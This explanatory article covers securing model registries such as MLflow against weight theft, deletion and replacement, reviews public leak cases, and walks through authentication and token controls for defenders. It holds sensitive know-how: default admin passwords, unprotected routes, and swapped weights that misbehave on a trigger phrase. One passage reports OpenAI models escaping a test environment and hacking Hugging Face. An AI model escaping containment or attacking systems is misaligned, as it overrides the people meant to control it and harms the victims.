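# Theft of proprietary model weights from artifact registries, and the access controls against it

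## What a model registry is and how weights can be taken, deleted or replaced

A model registry is software that lists the machine-learning models a company has trained, stores versions of each, and controls who may fetch or change them. Companies usually adopt one when several people are training, testing and deploying models at once and nobody knows anymore which file is current. A registry needs securing because it puts the company's most expensive files behind a single address that dozens of people and programs can reach.

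A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it with further training, and the owner cannot switch that copy off. Engineers use the word "artifact" for any file that training produces, including configuration files, charts and tables of data, but the weight files are the ones that matter to a thief.

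A hypothetical company has 40 registry users in three teams: one trains models, one tests them, and one runs them in the company's product. Its main asset is a language model with 70 billion parameters (treated here as 70 billion weights). Each parameter takes up 2 bytes, so the weights total 140 GB. That is a realistic size. *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, vLLM's guide to running a Meta model with the same number of parameters, also gives about 140 GB.

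A file that large is a little awkward to steal, but rounding the parameters shrinks it and leaves the model usable. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 cuts the size by about half, according to Hugging Face's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct FP8*. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* puts the 4-bit version at 35 GB, less than half the memory of a single 80 GB graphics processor. An intruder who can run a conversion job inside the company's network therefore has only a quarter as much data to carry out, though the copy loses some quality.

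### The four parts of a registry

MLflow, a widely used open-source program for tracking machine-learning work, includes a registry. Like most registries, it has a web interface, an API server (which answers requests from other programs), a metadata database and an artifact store. One program, the tracking server, provides both the web interface and the API, so MLflow's maintainers count three components, while the table lists four.

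| Part | What it does | What an intruder in control of it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Web interface | Shows models and versions in a browser and offers downloads | Whatever the logged-in user may do |
| API server | Answers requests from scripts and other servers | Fetch, change or delete any model within the server's reach |
| Metadata database | Holds names, version numbers and the address of each version's files | Point a trusted name at different files |
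| Artifact store | Holds the files, on a disk or in a cloud storage bucket | Copy, delete or replace weights without calling the registry |

The artifact store is separate from the database because weight files are too big for a database and programs read them less often than they read the metadata. As the maintainers of MLflow explain, cheap bulk storage such as Amazon's S3 suits them better. The S3 bucket has its own accounts, permissions and logs, and Amazon applies these regardless of the permissions in MLflow's database. Someone with credentials for the bucket can therefore take the model even if the company has secured the registry perfectly.

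### One model from upload to download

When the training team in the example finishes training its 140 GB model, the training script's last step is to "log" the model, which means sending its files to the artifact store and attaching them to the record of that training run. The model has no official name yet, so a colleague would have to know which run to look under.

Next, somebody registers the model under a name, such as "assistant". According to MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows*, if the name is new, MLflow creates it and makes the model version 1. If the name already exists, the model becomes the next version. Each version is a small database record. According to MLflow's *REST API*, its required fields are the name and a "source", which is the address of the model's files.

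The deployment team attaches an alias, a movable name such as "champion", to the version it wants customers to use, and production servers usually request the model by that alias rather than by version number. Other registries also have aliases; Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* compares them to tags on Docker software images and branches in the version-control system Git. When the team moves "champion" from version 1 to version 2, every production server that uses the alias loads version 2 the next time it fetches the model, without any change to the production code.

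To download a model, the client (the program making the request) gives MLflow the model's name and a version or alias. MLflow finds the record and reads the source address from it, and the client gets the files from that address.

A few small requests control what happens to a large file. For example, moving an alias takes only a few dozen bytes of text and can change the model that every customer uses. Someone watching only for large transfers would miss this change.

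### Who is asking, and what they may do

A registry should make two checks before allowing any of these requests. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorisation determines whether that person or program may do what it asks. Either check can fail while the other still works. A thief with a tester's password passes authentication, so only authorisation limits the damage. If the tester's account can read one model and change none, the thief can only copy that model.

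A training script may finish when nobody is there to type a password, so programs generally present an access token, a secret string that stands in for a password. MLflow, for example, has a setting for a "bearer" token, the standard web term for a token that the server accepts from anyone who presents it. Someone who copies the token out of a script therefore gets the same access as the script.

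Cloud machines often need no stored secret. A server or a job can run under a service identity, a cloud account with its own permissions, and the cloud provider verifies it automatically. An MLflow server on Amazon's cloud can get access to the bucket this way, so the company doesn't have to keep a storage password in a configuration file. But an intruder who gains control of the server may be able to act under its identity, which usually has access to every model.

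The example company must therefore manage 40 human accounts, a number of tokens for scripts, and at least two service identities, one for the registry server and one for the machines that run the product. What each can do depends on configuration. MLflow has graded permission levels, and MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* gives READ as the default for users without a specific grant. With that default, anyone who has one of the 40 passwords can download the 140 GB of weights, even if the account's owner doesn't work with them.

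### Through the server or straight to the bucket

Weights can get from the bucket to a user by different routes, and the route determines which check matters and where to find evidence of a download.

By default, a user who wants a file from MLflow asks the tracking server, which fetches it from the bucket under its own service identity, so the user never holds a storage credential. Other products do something similar. GitLab's *Model registry API*, for example, has a call that returns the model file itself. This arrangement gives the company a single place to check and record requests. But the storage service can't tell the 40 users apart, because every request comes from the server. MLflow's *Artifact Stores* warns that everyone with access to the server in this mode shares the server's access to the artifacts. Only MLflow's own permission checks can distinguish a tester from an administrator,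 and if those are off or faulty, no other check will limit what the tester can do.

An administrator can instead start the server so that it only tells clients where the files are. Each client then accesses the bucket directly and needs its own storage credentials. This is faster because the 140 GB no longer passes through one server, but MLflow's maintainers concede that it "might not be a good practice for access and security governance". If the example company works this way, up to 40 people hold credentials for the bucket, and closing someone's MLflow account when they leave doesn't revoke those credentials.

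Some organisations accept having to manage the second set of permissions. According to *MLFlow Tracking Server*, a staff guide from the UK Ministry of Justice, a new user receives a password for the server and, separately, read and write access to the relevant storage path. Limiting access to a path is sensible, but the department must still keep two access lists consistent.

Switching from direct access to the default does not change the storage location of existing experiments (folders of training runs). MLflow records that location when a team creates an experiment, so older experiments keep the direct one. A company that switches may wrongly believe it has closed the direct route entirely.

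The presigned link falls between these arrangements. When a client requests a file, the server makes its checks and replies with a temporary web address signed with its own storage credentials. The client then uses that address to fetch the file directly from the bucket, so it never needs permanent keys and the server doesn't have to transfer the file itself. MLflow's download links last 300 seconds by default, though the client can request a different period. Links in a rival tool last an hour, according to DVC's *Download model*. Anyone who has a link can use it until it expires, so pasting one into a chat channel lets everyone there download the model during that time.

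Presigned links also make the two main arrangements harder to tell apart. Since version 3.15.0, MLflow's web interface has used them for downloads when the files are stored directly on S3. Recent clients use them for large uploads even where the server nominally handles the files. They split the upload into 100 MB pieces, about 1,400 for the example model, and send each piece to the bucket under its own link. Anyone assessing a registry's security should find out which route the files actually take, because the server's traffic may include the request for a link but not the 140 GB transfer that followed.

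### What theft, deletion and replacement cost

Unauthorised download is the hardest of these harms to notice, because the thief takes only a copy and the product keeps running. It can also be very easy. *Hacking AI*, a post from around March 2023 by the security company Protect AI, pointed out that MLflow then had no login of its own, so anyone who could reach the server's web pages could find and download a model. MLflow has since added a login, which an administrator has to turn on.

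Theft permanently ends the owner's exclusive control of the weights. One way to estimate the loss is by how much the thief saves on training. OSS Report's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* lists 7.0 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H100s for training Meta's model. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $14 million, excluding salaries, data and failed attempts. The estimate also excludes harms that are harder to count. A thief who has the weights can train away the model's refusals, or search it for weaknesses indefinitely without the owner seeing.

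Deletion is easier to notice than theft, and the damage depends almost entirely on whether another copy exists. With a good backup, the example company loses some hours of service while it restores 140 GB. Otherwise it has to pay for training again, and the testing team has to start over because the retrained model will probably not behave quite like the old one.

MLflow's documentation describes deleting a registered model or version as irrevocable, but when someone deletes a training run, MLflow keeps the run's files in the artifact store until an administrator removes them with a separate command. This makes it possible to restore a run after a malicious deletion. However, a team that deletes an old run may wrongly assume the weights are gone, when anyone with read access to the artifact store can still copy them.

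Overwriting means putting different weights where users expect the original ones. An attacker with write access to the bucket can replace the file at its existing address without changing the database record. An attacker with rights in the registry can leave the original file alone, register a version whose source address points to other files, and move the "champion" alias to it. In both cases, the production servers load the substitute without reporting an error. The substitute might give wrong answers only when a certain phrase appears, which ordinary testing would be unlikely to catch. Some model file formats, including Python's pickle, can also run code on the machine that loads them, so a replaced model can give the attacker access to the production servers.

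The harm from a replaced model is hard to quantify. The owner has to work out when the change happened, which answers customers received from the altered model, and whether any of the stored versions can still be trusted. For a company whose model advises on loans or medicines, this could well be worse than having the weights stolen, but for a laboratory whose whole advantage lies in its weights, theft would be worse. A single control rarely protects against all of these harms. For example, a backup lets the owner restore a deleted model, but it doesn't prevent theft and gives a thief a second copy to target.

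Distillation copies a model's behaviour without taking its weights from the registry. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines it as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. The imitator sends the stronger model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory describing such campaigns as the core of several Chinese companies' development strategy. This traffic goes through the product that customers use, so even perfect permissions on the artifact store would not have stopped it.

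## What the public record of leaked weights shows

Very few companies have said publicly that someone took their model weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews research on advanced AI, with guidance from over 100 experts. It states that, as of December 2025, there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft".

Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and on average outperform the models that anyone can download. That makes them attractive targets for everyone from amateur hackers to governments. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public promises. AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

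To decide how much to spend on securing its registry, a company needs to know whether thefts are rare or just hard to detect. The answer depends partly on what counts as "confirmed" and as "theft", because weights from at least three companies became public without the owner's permission between October 2022 and January 2024.

### NovelAI's image models

Anlatan runs NovelAI, a paid service for writing stories and generating pictures. Its image generator, a customised version of the publicly available model Stable Diffusion, launched on 3 October 2022. Three days later an intruder broke into the company's code repositories, and people were soon sharing its software and models online.

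Anlatan's own complaints show that it lost models as well as source code, though some accounts mention only the code. GitHub (2022), the code-hosting site, published a takedown notice on 30 November in which the company accused a user of distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"), a forum post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, quotes another notice about leaked "checkpoint" files, which are saved copies of a model's weights. The post would be a poor source by itself, but it agrees with the GitHub notice, which Anlatan's representative swore was accurate under penalty of perjury.

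The anonymous post *2022年10月6日NovelAIのGitHubとセカンダリリポジトリ不正なアクセスで学習済みモデルが流出* (stopleakedmodel, 2023) attributes the leak to unauthorised access to NovelAI's GitHub and "secondary" repositories, and NovelAI gave much the same account on Twitter at the time. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder or explained how they got in. The intruder could have been an outsider with a stolen access token or someone who already had an account.

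No one has reported that a model registry was involved. But a code repository becomes an artifact store once someone puts weights in it, and every developer account and script that can read the code can then read the model. The most important control here would probably have been keeping the weights in separate storage that far fewer people and programs could read.

Anlatan's notice also gives an idea of how fast a stolen model spreads. It lists one repository and 23 copies of it, many with names advertising a version for graphics cards with little memory. Within eight weeks of the breach, strangers were offering the company's model in a form meant for home computers. The repository's front page linked to the leaked files, so removing the page would have removed the link but not the copies people had already downloaded.

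On a plain reading, this is a confirmed theft of weights three years before the date in Bengio and colleagues' statement. Their statement holds if "confirmed" requires a court or an independent investigator, or if it covers only the most expensive general-purpose models. The second reading fits the passage, which is about models costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Read that way, the statement offers little reassurance to an ordinary company, whose registry is probably more like Anlatan's repositories than a leading AI laboratory's systems.

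### Models that approved recipients passed on

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, which Meta gave to approved applicants under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. At 2 bytes per parameter, the largest model takes up 130 GB, nearly as much as the hypothetical company's 140 GB, but its size did little to slow its spread.

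Meta emailed each approved applicant a presigned download link, so whoever shared the files had no need to break into Meta's storage. The link's expiry did not affect copies already downloaded. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process and said it would keep giving researchers access. Nobody has publicly established which recipient shared the weights, or whether that person had applied honestly.

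If the recipient was a genuine researcher, authentication and authorisation both worked, because Meta knew who was asking and had chosen to give them the files. In that case, stricter permissions on Meta's registry would not have prevented the leak. Meta could have approved fewer people, or it could have run the models on its own servers and let researchers send them prompts. Keeping the models on its servers would have defeated much of the purpose of the release, since many researchers wanted to study and alter the weights directly. How much the leak harmed Meta is also debatable, because in July 2023 the company gave away the successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

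In late January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of a commercial model from the French company Mistral AI. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on social media that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model, which the company had made by retraining Llama 2.

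The uploader offered only compressed versions. The largest used roughly 5 bits per parameter, so it was under 50 GB. Mensch said that Mistral had watermarked the leaked version, which can help an owner trace a copy. His public response was otherwise mild, and he suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

The leak came from an insider at a customer that Mistral had approved to receive the weights. Once the files were on the customer's machines, only the customer could control which of its employees could copy them. Mistral's best chance to prevent the leak came earlier, when it could have given the customer access to a model running on Mistral's own servers instead of the files.

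Bengio and colleagues mention theft and leakage as separate ways for closed weights to get out, so neither LLaMA nor miqu contradicts their statement. The distinction matters less to someone securing a registry than it does in court, because in both cases the owner can't recall the public copies.

### Incidents without known loss of weights

People often cite several well-known incidents alongside these leaks, although nobody has shown that any weights left the company involved. These incidents still help a company judge which people and which mistakes it should worry about.

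From May 2022, according to US prosecutors, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The material ran to thousands of pages and covered Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates them in its data centres. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The charges concerned the hardware and software for training and running models, not model weights, and no registry was involved. The relevant control would have been better monitoring of uploads from company laptops. Copying into a notes application would not work for 140 GB of weights, but an insider who can download a model has other ways to move it.

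The case of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview involved unauthorized use of a model rather than theft of its weights. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026 because it feared that malicious actors would exploit its ability to find software vulnerabilities, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026). People without permission used it that month anyway. Someone who gets into a hosted model can send it prompts and read the answers, which may be dangerous with a model like this, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. The controls that matter here are the checks on the accounts of everyone with early access.

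A few days before that restricted release, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) attributes the leak to a packaging error. The code contains no weights, because Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model elsewhere. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in CPO Magazine, put the code at about 512,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, including 44 switches for unreleased features. Takedown requests did not contain the leak. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8000 times* attributes a separate leak about the Mythos model, days earlier, to human error in Anthropic's content management system.

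The Claude Code release was a packaging mistake, not a theft. A company could publish weights the same way, by including the wrong folder in a software package. The remedy is to check what each package contains before releasing it.

The OECD entry that records the packaging error has "Model Theft" in its title, but this refers to alleged distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers the same accusation against six China-based companies. Counting such reports as weight thefts would make the list much longer and misleading.

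### Fireworks AI in October 2026

The closest thing to a confirmed weight theft in 2026 is a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder reached the settings of customers' evaluation jobs, which included access tokens that the customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the credentials.

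In its first bulletin, Fireworks reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. It hired outside investigators, and on 9 November it published an update describing a considerably worse breach. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the update as saying that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. David's version of the update has "incomplete model weights" instead of "incomplete models".

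Fireworks also disclosed a second intrusion. On 23 October, attackers breached a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines, and the next day they used it to reach the company's development machines and run their own job there. Customers lost more data as a result. Claims Journal cites an unnamed person who said the breach of the cloud provider involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

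It's hard to tell from this whether anyone now has a working copy of a customer's model. "Incomplete" might mean that the intruder reached only some of a model's files, and a thief with half the files of a large model usually can't run it. It might also mean weights from an unfinished training run, which could well be usable, just not as good as the final ones. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese summary of the bulletin, takes the word in the second sense.

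It is similarly unclear whether the weights were copied out. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, writes in one place that the criminals stole "AI-specific data" and in another that they gained access to it. Fireworks has therefore confirmed that an intruder reached customers' weights, but nobody has publicly confirmed that a complete model was taken. It is reasonable to treat this as a probable partial theft. It came too late to affect Bengio and colleagues' statement, which stops at December 2025.

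The intruders may not have been after the weights. Fireworks linked the attack to a financially motivated group that practises "LLMjacking", using stolen credentials to run language models at the victim's expense and selling that access to others. Greig cites investigators at Mandiant, Google's security arm, who saw over $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Such a group has little use for a customer's half-trained model, but it can still obtain one if the stolen credentials happen to give access to it.

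Fireworks serves partly as a registry because it stores its customers' models and datasets, but it has not disclosed which storage system held the weights. Its repairs suggest which controls had been too loose. According to 杨, the company replaced credentials and service accounts, removed excess privileges, tightened network paths between systems, and strengthened logging. It also temporarily disabled some self-service dataset uploads and downloads. Narrower permissions on internal credentials would probably have done the most to keep the first intruder away from customers' weights.

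### The cases compared

| Case | What left | Route | Who did it | Was a registry involved? | Control that would have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Image model weights and source code | GitHub and secondary repositories | Unidentified intruder | None reported | Separate storage for weights, with few readers |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights of four language models | Approved download, then public file sharing | Unidentified, probably an approved recipient | Only Meta's download system, which worked as intended | Fewer recipients, or hosted access |
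| miqu, January 2024 | Compressed weights of an old Mistral model | A customer's copy, uploaded to Hugging Face | Employee of an early-access customer | None of Mistral's reported | Hosted access, or limits on copying at the customer |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | "Incomplete" customer weights, though copying is unconfirmed | Misused internal credentials | Financially motivated criminals | A platform that held customers' models | Narrower permissions for internal credentials |
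| Linwei Ding, from May 2022 | Documents on chips and software; no known weights | Work laptop to a personal cloud account | Google employee | No | Monitoring of uploads |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code; no weights | Packaging error | Anthropic, by accident | No | Checking packages before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model; no known weights | Unauthorised access to a hosted model | People without permission | None reported | Stricter checks on early-access accounts |

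### How much so few cases can prove

Four cases in about four years is a small number when so many companies train models. How reassuring that is depends on how often thefts become public, which nobody knows. Suppose that ten thefts from leading developers had taken place by December 2025, each with an independent 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that all ten stayed hidden would be 0.9^10, or about 35%, so finding no confirmed theft would be unremarkable. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be about 0.1%, and the lack of confirmed cases would be strong evidence that there had been far fewer than ten thefts.

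Probably only a small share of weight thefts are detected, because copying weights doesn't interrupt the product and a thief with valid credentials looks like an ordinary user. The Fireworks breach also exposed driver's licence data belonging to Uber, which had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. David notes that Uber's alerts never fired, because the intruder used Fireworks' credentials. Uber cut the connection on 9 October, two days after the intrusion, once Fireworks had told it what had happened.

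Google has some of the best security staff in the industry, but according to prosecutors it did not discover Ding's earlier uploads until the end of December 2023, about 19 months after they began.

Even a company that knows about an intrusion may take weeks to learn what it lost. Fireworks at first found no evidence that the intruders had accessed customer models, and it took just over a month, with professional help, to establish that they had accessed incomplete weights. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes how Notion, a productivity software company and Fireworks customer, received the news in stages. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion about a small set of data, which turned out to contain synthetic test material and no customer data. On 6 November it warned that the intruders might have reached customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed the final set, which included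 transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI. As a precaution, Notion had deleted all its data from Fireworks's systems on 4 November, but this could not remove any copies the intruders already had.

An owner that establishes a theft still has to decide whether to disclose it. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general over the driver's licence data. Weights contain no licence numbers, so a company that lost only its own model might have no customers to warn and strong commercial reasons to keep quiet. Fireworks was reportedly in talks about new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion when it published its update, but it could hardly have stayed silent because customers' data was involved. Bengio and colleagues point out that governments hold classified intelligence on threats that AI developers can't see, so governments may know of other cases.

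The public record also over-represents leaks by enthusiasts and people who wanted attention. The public knows about NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu because someone posted the files for strangers to download. A rival company or an intelligence service would more likely run the model privately, leaving outsiders little to notice. The LLaMA and miqu leaks therefore don't show that approved recipients cause half of all weight losses.

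The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence about quiet theft by a government, but better evidence about casual leaks. Demand for the weights of the leading closed models is very high, and if a hobbyist or a careless employee had released them, the files would probably have turned up on a file-sharing site within days, as LLaMA's did. Bengio and colleagues' statement is therefore fairly good evidence that casual leaks of those models were rare up to the end of 2025.

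### Whom to plan for first

A company that gives its weights to customers or researchers should plan for those recipients first. They account for two of the four cases, and the registry's permissions have no effect once an approved download finishes. The company's most useful decision, before anyone configures a server, is whether a customer needs the files or only the model's answers. Hosted access would have kept the miqu weights on Mistral's machines. If a recipient does need the files, the owner can limit how many organisations get them and ask which employees will be able to copy them.

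A company that does not release its weights should first guard against outside intruders who use stolen credentials. Misused credentials explain the Fireworks breach and may explain the one at NovelAI. The intruder can also be an AI model. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face.

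A company can plan for outsiders first and still protect against insiders, because the most useful control, limiting who can download the weights, works against both. In the hypothetical company, all 40 registry users can download the 140 GB model under the default permission. Suppose the company restricts downloads to five people on the training team and the service identity of the production machines, and has the testers send their questions to a running copy. Then neither a criminal who steals a tester's password nor a resentful tester can fetch the weights through the registry.

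Public cases offer little guidance about the remaining risk, the five people who still have access. Ding, the best-documented insider, took documents rather than weights. The miqu leaker worked for a customer and was, by Mensch's account, enthusiastic, which suggests that clear rules might have been enough to stop the upload. Most companies can reasonably address stolen passwords first and the risk from these five people second. A laboratory whose weights would interest a foreign government should probably treat both as equally urgent, because a government can recruit or coerce an employee, and such thefts are the least likely to have become public.

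## Checking who is asking: passwords, tokens and machine accounts

MLflow's login is off by default. An administrator turns it on by installing an extra component, setting a secret key and adding an option to the command that starts the server, according to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*. The option must be included every time the server starts. Restarting from an old script that lacks it turns off the login, although MLflow keeps the users and permissions in its database. The hypothetical company should therefore put the option in the script that starts the server automatically.

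The login uses HTTP basic authentication, an old web standard in which the client sends a username and password with each request. The standard encodes the password but doesn't encrypt it, so the server also needs HTTPS to encrypt the connection. Without HTTPS, anyone who can watch the network traffic can read all 40 passwords.

### Test every route without a password

A server can leave some routes (addresses that accept requests) open even when authentication is turned on. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* describes such a flaw in MLflow 3.9.0 and earlier when run under uvicorn, a common web server program. Among its newer routes, MLflow required a login only for the "gateway" routes. People without a login could still reach the routes that accept trace data (records of what an AI application did) and those that run jobs.

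The job routes were more dangerous. A stranger could submit jobs, read their results and cancel other people's. GitLab lists a related advisory that applies only if an administrator has enabled job execution and approved at least one job function. If an approved job does something privileged, a stranger might be able to run code on the server, and that code can usually read every model.

An administrator can look for this kind of gap by sending each route a request with no credentials. MLflow should return HTTP error code 401, which means the login failed. Code 403 means the login worked but the user lacks permission. Any other response from a route that handles models, jobs or user accounts needs an explanation. The test is worth repeating after every upgrade, because new features add new routes.

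### Replace the default password before opening the server

The first time MLflow starts with authentication on, it creates an administrator account called "admin". MLflow's public documentation gives the default password as "password" or "password1234", depending on the edition. This account can read, change and delete everything, and setting its permission to "none" has no effect. If a company turns on authentication but doesn't change the password, anyone who has read the documentation can log in as administrator.

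MLflow advises changing the default password as soon as possible. In February 2026, the default received a CVE number, the public identifier of a known software flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the flaw as hard-coded default credentials in MLflow's configuration file. It scores 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. The default is documented and any administrator can change it, but the score reflects what an attacker gains and how little effort it takes. An attacker needs only one guess to run code as the administrator.

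MLflow uses the password in the configuration file only if the administrator account doesn't exist yet, so if someone edits the file after the first start, the old password still works even though the file shows the new one. The administrator can avoid this by setting the password in the file before the first start, or by starting the server where nobody else can reach it and changing the password through MLflow itself. Either way, the administrator should then check that logging in with the default password fails.

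Ordinary accounts need good passwords too, because MLflow does not limit login attempts, according to the same documentation that gives "password" as the default. At an assumed 100 guesses a second, an attacker could try a list of ten million common passwords in about 28 hours. Trying every 12-character password of random letters and digits at that speed would take about a trillion years. Some accounts may have no password at all, because an administrator could create a user without one in version 2.18. MLflow fixed this in 2.19.0, but a company that has since upgraded should check for accounts created before the upgrade.

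### Connect the company's own sign-in

Built-in passwords are adequate for a handful of people. With 40, the company has to maintain a second staff list, and when a tester leaves, somebody has to remember to delete the MLflow account as well as the email account. Single sign-on avoids this by having the registry use the company's existing login service, which can also require a second factor such as a code from a phone.

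According to MLflow's *SSO (Single Sign-On)*, a company can connect its sign-in with a plugin or a reverse proxy, a separate server that receives every request before the registry does. A proxy that requires a login would have protected the job routes that MLflow 3.9.0 left open, provided nobody had exempted them. The company must also block every connection to MLflow that doesn't come from the proxy, or people can bypass the login. A simple proxy doesn't identify users to MLflow. Without each user's name in a form it trusts, MLflow can't distinguish testers from administrators, and permissions for individual models stop working.

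A plugin runs inside MLflow and doesn't have this problem. The best-known one uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets a login service confirm a user's identity to another program. PyPI's *OIDC auth plugin for MLflow* lists group permissions as a feature, so the example company could give the testing team one set of rights instead of setting up each tester separately. Third parties maintain the plugin, so the company would have one more piece of software to keep up to date. The plugin also accepts basic authentication, which is convenient for old scripts but lets anyone with an old password that still works skip the phone code.

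For the example company, the plugin is probably the better choice for telling users apart, with a proxy in front of it if the staff can maintain both.

Single sign-on adds another check that can fail. JFrog's Artifactory server, which stores software packages and can also store models, supports sign-in through SAML, an older standard with the same purpose as OIDC. In August 2026 JFrog disclosed a flaw in how Artifactory verified SAML sign-in messages. Under some conditions, a user who had one valid message could impersonate someone else. JFrog also disclosed that a deleted user's credentials could keep working for a short time. An administrator who removes a departing employee should test that the old credentials no longer work.

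### Issue narrow tokens that expire

Scripts also have to log in. With MLflow's built-in system, a script uses a username and password, usually from environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program) or from a file in the user's home directory. The file stores the password unencrypted. A script that uses a tester's password can do everything the tester can, for as long as the password remains valid.

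A token can grant less access than a password, and it can expire. MLflow's client has a setting for sending tokens, but MLflow's *Custom Authentication* gives token-based login as an example of what needs a plugin. A company that relies on the built-in login therefore has no expiring tokens.

Suppose a tester at the example company pastes a token into a notebook (a document that mixes code and results) and uploads the notebook to a public website. Nobody notices for 90 days. The damage depends on whether all 40 users share one permanent token or each person has their own, which expires after an hour.

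| | One shared permanent token | Individual one-hour tokens |
|---|---|---|
| How long the leaked token works | 90 days | At most one hour |
| Chance that a stranger finds it in time, if finding it takes a day on average | Nearly 100% | About 4% |
| What the stranger can do with it | Download any model, upload versions, move the "champion" alias | Download the one model the tester works on |
| Whom the log identifies | Any of 40 people | One tester |
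| Work needed to replace it | Change every script that uses it, while jobs fail | None |

The 4% assumes that discovery is equally likely at any moment, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−1/24) for the first hour. The shared token has to permit everything that any of the 40 users does, including uploads. If a tester who only reads models leaked it, a stranger could replace the model that customers use.

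One-hour tokens give much less protection against a fast thief. At 1 gigabit per second, the 140 GB of weights take about 19 minutes to download. If automated programs watch the website and find a new token within five minutes on average, one of them will almost certainly have time to copy the model before the token expires. Some servers also check a token only when a download starts, so a download that begins in the token's last minute may still finish.

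The one-hour limit also gives less protection if a thief controls the tester's laptop. Users won't log in again every hour, so their software usually holds a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that it exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who copies the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens until the refresh token expires or someone cancels it.

The first improvement is therefore to give each person a separate token with narrow permissions, and the second is to make tokens expire quickly. A company that can't yet issue tokens that last only an hour still gains a lot from individual tokens that last, say, 30 days and only allow each person to read the models they need. If a token leaks, the company will know whose it was, and nobody will be able to overwrite anything with a tester's token.

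### Give automated jobs their own identities

If a three-week training job starts with a token that lasts an hour, the token expires long before the job uploads the finished model. Engineers often give the job a permanent token instead, which then stays in a settings file for years. At Fireworks AI, the intruder reached such tokens in the settings of customers' evaluation jobs.

It is safer for the job to ask for a token when it is ready to upload. On a cloud machine, it can authenticate with its service identity. Many services that build and test code can sign a short statement naming the code repository and the job, which the cloud provider exchanges for temporary credentials. MLflow's client can also sign requests with Amazon cloud credentials, for servers behind Amazon's own checks. It sends a signature made with the secret key instead of the key itself.

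Each kind of job should have its own identity. The example company's production machines only need to read one model. Its training jobs need to add versions under one name, but not to delete versions or move "champion". If both use the same identity, an intruder on a production machine can also upload a model. Short-lived credentials don't prevent this, because an intruder who stays on the machine can keep requesting new ones. Theft of the cloud credentials is a separate danger with its own controls.

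Jobs on a company's own hardware sometimes have no provider to confirm their identity, so they may need a stored token. The best the company can do then is limit the token's permissions, keep it in a secrets manager, and replace it on a schedule.

### Search for tokens that have already leaked

Programmers leak tokens mostly by writing them into code and then sharing the code. In 2023 researchers at Lasso Security measured how common this was for Hugging Face tokens. They searched GitHub and Hugging Face for text in the tokens' format. GitHub showed only the first 100 results of each search, so they ran more searches with different opening characters for the token. They then sent each token they found to a Hugging Face service that reports whether a token works, whom it belongs to and what it can do.

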